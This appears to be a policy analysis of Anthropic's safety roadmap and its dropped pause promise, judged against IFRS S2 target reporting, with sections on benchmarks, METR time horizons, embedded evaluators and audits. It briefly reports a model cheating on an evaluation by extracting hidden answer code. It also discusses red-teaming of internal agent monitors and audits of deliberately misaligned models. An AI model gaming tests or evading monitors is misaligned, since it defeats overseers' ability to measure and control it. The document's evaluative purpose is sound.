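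Anthropic also set the two policy goals in October, more than three months after it had declared the previous one complete. The first is to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic had not reported publishing it by 24 November. The second concerns ways for governments to influence the speed of AI development. Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it would miss the goal only if it published neither.

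### How the record measures up to IFRS S2

IFRS S2 does not apply to safety goals, but its rules on climate targets are a useful test of Anthropic's reporting on its goals. The company does best on revisions. It logged and dated its changes, including the correction of a mistyped deadline, and usually gave a reason. None of its goals simply disappeared, as the emissions targets of 320 companies did in the study by Lu, Kim and Jiang. However, Anthropic admits that some of the alignment work fell short but never describes the alignment goal as missed.

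The least satisfactory revision is the one Anthropic calls a clarification. In February it promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". On 10 July it changed this to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the updated constitution, whether inside or outside the company. If Anthropic changed its internal version on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 July, the original wording would require publication by 30 May, and the new wording by 29 September. The public may not need to see a version that no deployed model was trained on, but Anthropic did not give that reason, and readers who relied on the word "clarified" would not know that the deadline could now fall months later.

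Anthropic's record on metrics is weaker. Only the red-teaming goal had a demanding measure that the company fixed in advance. The goals to publish a policy document or write a report are easy to measure by whether the document exists, but its existence doesn't show that it is good. For its main security goal, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, which could mean 60% or 90%. The alignment goal relied on terms such as "thoroughly" and "meaningful signal", so people could easily disagree about whether the company has met it.

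Anthropic published how confident it was in several of its goals, which the rules on climate targets do not require. This helps readers tell easy goals from hard ones. Over several years, it would also let them check whether the company tends to be too optimistic, but seven results are too few for that.

The roadmap gives the least detail about dependencies. Anthropic says that many of its goals need several departments to cooperate, and acknowledges in its policy that this work can conflict with commercial priorities. But it doesn't list the staff, computing power or outside conditions that each goal requires. The postponed security project, which lost resources to another goal on the same roadmap, shows why such a list would help. In April, Anthropic warned that it might give the project lower priority once it had the results of the first phase, but it did so before that phase was finished.

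Anthropic also decided for itself whether it had met each goal. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its safety work succeeded. Employees can compare the full roadmap with what they see at work and anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. IFRS S2 would at least require a company to disclose whether a third party had validated its target.

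### The promise to pause

Anthropic introduced the roadmap in February 2026, in the same rewrite that removed its best-known promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The rewrite replaced that promise with goals Anthropic could miss without having to pause.

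The old promise always had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how it changed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

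Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. It found that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had weak evidence for persuading other companies and governments to act. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that future models might need. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

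Version 3.4 still contains some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to make a strong safety case. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will at least match their protections and delay until it can. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely situation. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

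Mowshowitz concludes that the new policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He accepts that a company can have firm commitments alongside softer goals, but he sees no firm ones here because Anthropic can rewrite any of them. He is particularly concerned that nothing in the policy stops the company from releasing a model. He also fears that Anthropic will stop making the preparations it would need to be able to pause. He thinks everything now depends on whether people trust the company.

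Mowshowitz also wonders whether Anthropic avoids the word "commitment" so that missing a goal can't violate California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. There is no direct evidence for this, though Anthropic, like OpenAI, meets its legal duties through a separate document.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Version 3.0, has defended the change in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Williams and Freund summarise one argument for it, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger enormous costs or even a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky also thinks it is an advantage that a Risk Report can't block a release, because its authors can then be more honest.

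If missing a roadmap goal could stop a product launch, managers would have good reason to choose easy goals and interpret the results generously. Anthropic admitted that it tested its alignment arguments less than it had intended, which is some evidence that softer goals allow more candour. But a company can admit small failures while keeping quiet about large ones, and outsiders have no independent account to compare with Anthropic's.

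Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and pausing would have sent a believable warning. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the company did not weaken its existing protections.

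They value the roadmap because it sets out concrete steps, while the old policy described later safety standards only in broad terms. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. They suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its roadmap goals. This promise would be fairly easy to make, and it would have helped readers assess the May postponement by showing how much Anthropic was still spending on the goals as a whole.

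Whether the roadmap can make up for the lost promise depends on how Anthropic treats a goal that would require it to delay a model or turn away revenue. As far as its log shows, no goal has done so yet. Anthropic's results so far, like BP's cuts to emissions from its own operations, have mostly required relatively little sacrifice. If a safety goal clashed with the release of an important model, the policy would generally let Anthropic release the model, postpone the goal and record the reason in its log.

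## Can a safety research goal be written as a target with milestones and dependencies?

Anthropic's red-teaming goal was fairly easy to judge because the company had said in advance what its system had to beat. Its alignment goal had no such test, and Anthropic retired that goal in October while it worked out what to aim for instead. A developer can give almost any safety goal a date, milestones and a list of dependencies, but will often struggle to find a metric that shows whether anything has become safer.

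### Emissions have a unit and safety does not

IFRS S2 requires companies to report their emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. With a single unit, a steelmaker can add the emissions from its furnaces to those from its lorries, and investors can compare the total with last year's. The unit is partly a convention, because scientists had to choose a period over which to compare carbon dioxide with methane, which breaks down much faster. But almost everyone uses it. Companies also know what zero emissions would look like. Engineers know roughly how to reach that in electricity generation, although steel and cement are harder.

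Safety research has no common unit, so there is no way to add a better jailbreak filter to a better audit and get a total. It is also unknown which research would make a much smarter system safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety also depends on who uses a system and for what. The ability that lets a model tutor chemistry students can help someone else cause harm, so a score for the model alone can't establish how safe it is.

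AI researchers do have benchmarks, or standard sets of questions or tasks, and many are said to measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether these safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and 0% would mean unrelated ones.

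The correlation with general capabilities was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Maths scores on the SAT and ACT are about as closely correlated. A developer could therefore report progress on ethics and truthfulness by training a larger model, without doing any new safety work. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

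More capable chat models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear (a correlation of −66.8%), and scores on several bias tests correlated only weakly with capability. These tests would make better targets, because a developer couldn't reach them just by building a bigger model. But as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety.

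The models in that study are now old, but a larger study found similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, but correlations among tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Accuracy on a test called BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

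Desai and colleagues caution that the tests may disagree because "bias" covers several different things, rather than because of poor design. Either way, a developer that chooses its own bias benchmark partly determines its result.

### Four kinds of milestone

When nobody trusts the final measure, a plan has to rely more on earlier signs of progress. The table sorts milestones by how close they are to an actual reduction in risk, using invented examples for an AI developer.

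| Kind | Steelmaker | AI developer | How the developer could meet it without making anything safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (staff, money, compute) | Set aside the money for an electric furnace | Double the staff working on alignment | Relabel existing staff as alignment researchers |
| Activity (work carried out) | Finish the engineering study | Test 20 models for hidden goals | Run tests too weak to find any |
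| Output (something built) | Build the furnace | Build a system that monitors AI agents | Leave the system switched off in most of the company |
| Outcome (a measured fall in risk) | Emit 0.19 million tonnes less a year | Cut expert attackers' success rate from 20% to 5% | Invite weaker attackers |

Inputs are the easiest to count. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the working weeks its researchers had recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly through hiring and partly because existing researchers changed projects. This measure is useful, and OpenAI could turn it into a dated commitment. But if a company's total research effort doubled over the same period, a 77% rise would mean that safety's share had fallen.

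The IFRS Foundation makes a similar distinction between activity and outcome in its guidance. It suggests that a company might set targets both for how many suppliers it talks to about climate change and for the results, such as evidence that suppliers cut their emissions. A steelmaker could hold 200 meetings with suppliers without any of them cutting emissions. Likewise, Anthropic's check of its training data counts as a completed activity whether the data was clean or the check was poor.

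Outputs are more convincing because outsiders can sometimes try them. One output is Anthropic's prototype for verifying model outputs, but it reduces risk only if Anthropic uses it widely and it works against a determined attacker.

Even an outcome measure can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark that tests how well a model judges whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share *p* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*). On R-Judge *p* is 52.7%, so this useless strategy scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

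Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so both results could be right. But a developer could truthfully describe the model as the safest of the group or as one that flags almost everything as harmful, depending on which benchmark it cited.

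A developer can report progress on outcome milestones more honestly by including how much of an improvement came from general capability. Suppose its new model scores 7 points higher on a safety benchmark, and results from other models suggest that the gain in capability alone would have added 5. Safety research could then be credited with at most about 2 points. The estimate would be rough, but with it in the report, the developer could not credit safety research with all 7.

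### Dependencies and preconditions

A safety plan can borrow the idea of a dependency directly from climate reporting. A project to monitor a developer's own AI agents might depend on records from every research team, compute for the monitoring model and engineers from another department. The developer could also add a precondition, such as a promise that staff won't use a new model for research until the monitoring covers it.

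The difference between a dependency and a precondition matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the records arrive three months late and delay the monitoring by as long. If the developer listed the records as a dependency, readers can see why the monitoring is late. If it also made monitoring a precondition for using the new model, its use is delayed by three months too. Without that precondition, staff start using the model on schedule with nobody monitoring it, and the developer can cite the published dependency to excuse the delay.

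A dated plant closure in a climate plan is something close to a precondition. IFRS S2 mentions plans to decommission carbon-intensive operations as an example of what a company might disclose. The IFRS Foundation suggests that power companies explain how they will phase out coal and which of their plants face a mandatory phase-out. It also suggests that they give a plant's capacity, age and remaining working life, so that readers can judge whether the company means it.

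If the hypothetical steelmaker had promised to shut its coal furnace on 31 December 2026, whether or not the electric one had power, it would have lost production as well as credibility when the grid connection came late. A precondition differs from this closure because it prevents a new activity until some work is done, rather than stopping an existing one on a fixed date. The exact climate equivalent would be a promise not to open a gas plant until its carbon capture equipment works. IFRS S2 has no separate field for such a promise, although a company could include it when describing its strategy.

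Preconditions are probably less necessary in climate plans than in safety plans. The steelmaker's old furnace emits about as much as before while the company waits for its grid connection, but an AI developer may train and release more capable models while it waits for a safeguard, so the safeguard has more to protect against when it arrives.

Anthropic promises on its roadmap page to extend its current protections to more uses of its models if those models could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. It doesn't promise on that page to hold a model back until it has done so.

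A precondition needs a clear test of when the work is finished, and managers who want to launch a product will be tempted to apply that test generously. A developer that can't say what "finished" means for a piece of research will find it hard to write an honest precondition.

### What a 138-day delay could mean

Anthropic postponed the first phase of its extreme-security project by 138 days, from 15 May to 30 September 2026. A delay of that length would be minor for a steelworks, but its importance for an AI developer depends partly on how far the models advance in the meantime.

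One way to estimate this is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(138/*d*) over a 138-day delay.

The table uses three doubling times. Two come from METR's January 2026 update, which gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. The third, 122 days, is about four months, the doubling time that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original plot.

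| Doubling time | Growth over 138 days | A horizon of 8 hours on 15 May becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.9 times | 23 hours |
| 122 days | 2.2 times | 18 hours |
| 196 days | 1.6 times | 13 hours |

This is only an illustration. The delay did not make Anthropic's models 2.9 times more dangerous. The first phase was a planning exercise, and the resources went to other security work. Lewis (2026) also argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal improvement. A model that can do tasks 2.9 times as long may be slightly or far more dangerous.

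The growth factors seem fairly robust to errors in the estimates of how long people take over each task. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error in the 89-day figure would put the growth at between 2.7 and 3.3 times, a smaller range than the one in the table.

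It is less clear whether the tests still work on the newest models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

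The tests may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of research tasks AI can handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. On tasks that need judgement, a 138-day delay may therefore matter less than the table suggests.

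### Dates or capability levels

A developer could avoid guessing how fast AI will advance by tying its milestones to model capabilities instead of dates. It might promise to finish its monitoring system before any of its models can do a week of research work unaided. Unlike a fixed date, this deadline would come sooner if progress sped up and later if it slowed.

But people have to agree on when a model has reached the level. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human timings could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 122 days, a milestone tied to a particular horizon could fall due about 147 days too early or too late, which is longer than Anthropic's delay.

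A dispute has arisen over whether Anthropic has met the threshold that serves as a second deadline for its roadmap, an AI-driven doubling in the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

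METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is the best public figure, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be clearly below a doubling or well above it. Outsiders can't easily check the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

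In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If Cotra is right, Anthropic reached its capability deadline while its goals on automated investigations and internal monitoring were still pending, but by Anthropic's own account it still had a little time. The January 2027 date for those two goals matches the danger less closely than the capability deadline does, but there will be no dispute about when the date arrives.

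A plan should probably use both. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come later than 2027, and also if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback. A developer could cover both cases with a milestone such as this:

> The monitoring system will cover all internal research by 1 January 2027, or before staff use any model that completes half of our week-long research tasks, whichever comes first. An outside evaluator will run the tasks. If the evaluator can't get a reliable result, we will assume the model has reached this level.

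The last sentence matters because the tests seem most likely to fail on the most capable models. Without it, a developer could keep postponing the work while evaluators argued over the result.

### Two model entries

The next table applies the fields of IFRS S2 to two safety goals at a hypothetical developer. Both resemble Anthropic's goals for red-teaming and alignment, but all the figures are invented. The last row covers preconditions, for which IFRS S2 has no field.

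| Field | Automated red-teaming | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Metric, 33(a) | Share of the serious weaknesses reported by bounty participants that the system also finds within 48 hours | None for alignment itself. Stand-in: how many deliberately misaligned models auditors catch, and how many normal models they wrongly flag |
| Objective, 33(b) | Find jailbreaks before attackers do | Make sure models follow the developer's stated principles |
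| Part covered, 33(c) | Filters for biological and chemical weapons | All models that staff use for research |
| Period, 33(d) | January to December 2027 | January 2027 to June 2028 |
| Base period, 33(e) | Second half of 2026, when the system found 55% | None; the first trial will set it |
| Milestones, 33(f) | 70% by June 2027, on the way to a target of 90% | Build 20 misaligned and 20 normal models by June 2027; hold the first blind trial by September 2027. Target: catch 18 of the 20, with at most two false alarms |
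| Absolute or intensity, 33(g) | Relative to human participants | A rate per model audited |
| Outside agreement, 33(h) | None exists | None exists |
| Third-party validation, 34(a) | Outside biosecurity experts checked the list of weaknesses | None |
| Key assumptions, 14(a)(iv) | Participants are as skilled as likely attackers | Real misalignment resembles the kinds that researchers planted |
| Dependencies, 14(a)(iv) | Enough skilled participants; access to the newest filters | Compute to train 40 models; better interpretability tools |
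| Precondition (added) | No release of a model until the system has attacked its filters for 48 hours | No research use of a model until auditors have examined it; no pass mark yet |

Readers can recalculate the figures in the red-teaming entry. If bounty participants reported 40 serious weaknesses, the system found 22 of them in the base period and must find 36 by the end of 2027. The entry also shows that the developer could reach 90% without improving its system if the next bounty attracts fewer experts, because the weaknesses they report will be easier to find.

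This is still an output target, because finding jailbreaks protects nobody until someone fixes them. The developer could add an outcome, such as how many hours a skilled attacker needs to get past the filters after the fixes. A reader who saw only "90%" might assume that the filters stop 90% of attacks, which the figure doesn't show.

The most informative word in the alignment entry is "None" in the metric field. IFRS S2 allows qualitative targets, so a developer can admit that it has no number instead of inventing one. The stand-in tests the auditors, not the models the company uses. Wang and colleagues' example shows why it needs both figures. Auditors who flagged all 40 models would catch every misaligned one and still get an F1 score of 0.67.

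Twenty misaligned models is also a small sample. If the auditors caught 18, their true success rate on models of that kind could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If real misalignment looks different from the planted kind, even a perfect score might be little evidence that the auditors would catch it. Much of the uncertainty is therefore in the assumptions row, where the Transition Plan Taskforce would have looked for greenwishing.

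Using rates creates a further problem because a rate can fall while the total rises, as with a steelmaker's emissions intensity target. If a developer halves the share of its AI agents' actions that cause harm while the number of actions grows fivefold, the number of harmful actions rises to two and a half times what it was. A plan that uses a rate should also give the total.

### Can anyone schedule research?

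Nobody can promise a discovery by a certain date, and OpenAI's 2023 promise to solve alignment in four years is a good reason to distrust anyone who tries. But developers set dates for other difficult research when they want to, as OpenAI has for its automated AI researcher.

Other fields have published research schedules without knowing how the research would turn out. From the 1990s until 2016, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of what future chips would require, looking up to 15 years ahead. The tables used red to mark requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing. A safety plan could similarly distinguish milestones that need only engineering from those that need a method nobody has found yet. Chipmakers had an easier task, though, because they could measure their progress in nanometres and expected to profit from it.

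Cryptography is a closer comparison. Nobody can measure directly how secure a new encryption method is, so experts gain confidence in it as skilled attackers keep failing to break it. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for methods that could withstand a future quantum computer. It set a November 2017 deadline for entries and expected three to five years of public analysis, followed by draft standards about two years later. The first drafts came out in August 2023, within that range.

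NIST had scheduled the testing without knowing which methods would pass. In July 2022 it kept a method called SIKE in the competition for further study. Within weeks, two researchers published an attack that broke a version of SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. That ruled out SIKE, but the programme continued with its other candidates.

An AI developer could likewise set dates for its experiments and decisions but not for discoveries. It could promise to run the blind trial by September 2027, publish the result whatever it is, and decide by December whether to continue with the method, rather than promise to solve deception by 2028. It could meet all three milestones even if the method failed. To discourage a rushed or weak trial, it could publish the design before starting.

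The plan can be less precise about later work. The IFRS Foundation accepts that companies may describe short-term actions in more detail than later ones, because the later ones are more uncertain. A developer could give firm dates for the next six months and date ranges for the following year. Beyond that, it could list the questions it still has to answer and what it would refuse to build until it had answered them.

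## How could outsiders check that a safety milestone was met?

Anthropic judged all seven of its finished roadmap goals itself. To check those judgements, an outsider has to find out whether the work was done, whether it met the standard set in advance, and whether that standard was a good one. Several organisations now examine frontier developers, some by working inside the company, but they mostly study how dangerous current models are. None of them has the regular job of checking whether a developer met each of its dated safety goals.

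### Three questions for a checker

Suppose a developer promises that a monitoring system will cover all its internal AI research by 1 January 2027, and announces on that date that it does. A checker can tell from the system's logs whether it is running, but needs a full list of the company's research systems to tell whether it covers everything. If there are 400 systems and only 372 send records, coverage is 93% and the developer has missed its goal. Neither check shows whether the monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent.

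The best way to find out whether a monitoring system works is to attack it. METR's *Updates* describes two such exercises. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. That exercise also found new vulnerabilities. Before these vulnerabilities were found, either company could truthfully have reported that it had built a monitoring system.

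The evidence a checker needs depends on whether the milestone is an input, an activity, an output or an outcome.

| Milestone | Did the work happen? | Did it meet the test? | Was the test a good one? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: double the staff working on alignment | Payroll and job records | Count staff on both dates, using the same definition of alignment work | Experts judge whether a lack of staff was holding the work back | Personnel records and interviews |
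| Activity: test 20 models for hidden goals | Dated logs and results | Compare each test with the design published beforehand | Checkers plant a hidden goal in another model and see whether the tests find it | Test code, results and the models themselves |
| Output: monitor all internal research | The system's logs | Compare its coverage with a full list of research systems | Checkers try to get past it | Internal systems, with permission to attack them |
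| Outcome: cut expert attackers' success rate from 20% to 5% | Records of every attempt, including the failures | Recalculate the rate and repeat a sample of attacks | A second team attacks; experts judge whether either team resembles real attackers | Safeguards, attack records and skilled attackers |

Records are the cheapest evidence, but the developer produces them, so a checker should at least choose which ones to see. Repeating an experiment is more convincing but much more expensive. The third question always needs some expert judgement. A developer can get it before starting work by showing experts the test design, when nobody has a reason to defend the result because nobody knows it yet. In climate reporting, assurers mostly deal with the first two questions, while target validators answer a version of the third.

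### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy describes fairly strong outside review for its Risk Reports. The reviewer receives the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must assess the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

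Anthropic has to arrange this review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can ask for a review at any time, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

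*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since declared, in a stock market filing on 10 November, that it had met that threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states with some uncertainty that this model has not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The duty to arrange a review, however, depends on a particular model crossing the threshold. Read literally, the policy therefore lets Anthropic declare the threshold met without having any model that makes a review compulsory.

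Anthropic has invited more scrutiny than its policy requires. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk documents since October 2025, beginning with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but called for more analysis in places. Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research.

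All five reviews concern the risk from existing models, not the roadmap. Under the current policy, a reviewer could also review the roadmap and comment on missed goals, because every Risk Report has to discuss any missed goals and changes to the roadmap, and a full external review has to cover every section. But the reviewer would be judging Anthropic's account of the work, and would need further access to inspect the work itself.

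### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

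The terms Anthropic announced ten days later are fairly close to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and about the same internal tools as its own risk evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data or legal advice, and they normally can't see the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can insist on redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can complain publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. But Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports at first from evaluation firms it hasn't worked with before.

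OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The details below come from Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A broader study of monitoring still needs final agreement |
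| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce has the most useful assignment for anyone who doubts a developer's tests, because it will study whether the tests are good. But Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can speak only to some employees and don't get access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what checking a milestone would involve. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so the scope may grow.

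OpenAI also lets Apollo publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This is a reasonable protection against gossip, but it may also keep Apollo from publishing some of the best evidence of a missed milestone, such as an engineer's remark that half the company never switched the system on.

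Employees may also be afraid to talk to outsiders. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes one former employee's claim that staff now fear speaking to outsiders.

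METR's agreement with Anthropic covers future plans, at least in principle, because METR can publish on the company's practices as well as its risks. METR could ask in January whether the internal monitoring goal had been met and examine the system directly, but it would have to decide that this was a good use of six people's time.

### Audits, regulators and scorecards

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Such audits compare what a company does with what the law and its own published policies require. They would cover a dated research goal only if the developer had put it in one of those policies, which a cautious lawyer would advise against for the same reason as under California's SB 53.

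Two Californian bills, described here in their 2025 form, concern who does the checking. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Certification would mainly cover a developer's present practice, although an approved body could presumably ask for a forward plan before certifying a developer. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would make it harder for a developer to hire an auditor with a bad record, but the bill would not decide what auditors examine.

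In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This wording covers present practice. A company could also ask its auditor to look at next year's goals, but the promise does not require this.

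The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the outside checkers discussed here. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, require access to the models, including their source code, and test them or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

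The office can also look further ahead than the American auditors. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must send it risk forecasts, and it could use these to ask whether the matching safeguards will be ready in time. But its job is to enforce the Act, so it can't punish a developer for missing a voluntary research goal.

Groups that publish scorecards have no power over companies, but they can assess whatever they choose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the main developers. One category, "existential safety", includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling much more capable systems. In the July 2025 edition, no company got more than a D in that category, although Anthropic got a C+ overall. The panel relies on public documents and companies' answers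 to a survey, so it can tell that a plan is missing more easily than it can check whether a company has carried one out.

Amodei has since proposed a much tougher system, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under his 30 November proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block their training or release. Companies would have to assess the risks before training. This would make some promised safeguards a legal condition of training or release, but a regulator could still ignore a research goal that no particular model depended on.

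### A worked review: the machine that beat the bug bounty

Anthropic's claim that its automated system beat the participants in its bug bounty is a good example because the company set the test in advance and the result is mostly numerical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, which required the system to match or exceed the "collective abilities" of all the participants. Anthropic later reported 23 wins and a tie against the best human entries.

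A reviewer who wanted to confirm the claim would need to see at least the following.

| Evidence | Why it matters | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The test plan, dated before the runs | Shows whether Anthropic chose the questions and scoring rules fairly | The eight questions are the best results from a longer list |
| Logs of every run, including failed ones | Shows how many attempts the system needed | Each reported result is the best of hundreds |
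| The entries from both sides, with the source hidden | Lets outside biosecurity experts score them again | The experts often prefer the human entry |
| A list of the distinct weaknesses each side found | Tests the claim about collective ability | The system found one trick and used it everywhere |
| The conditions each side worked under | Shows whether the contest was fair | The system had seen the winning human entries, or could make far more attempts |
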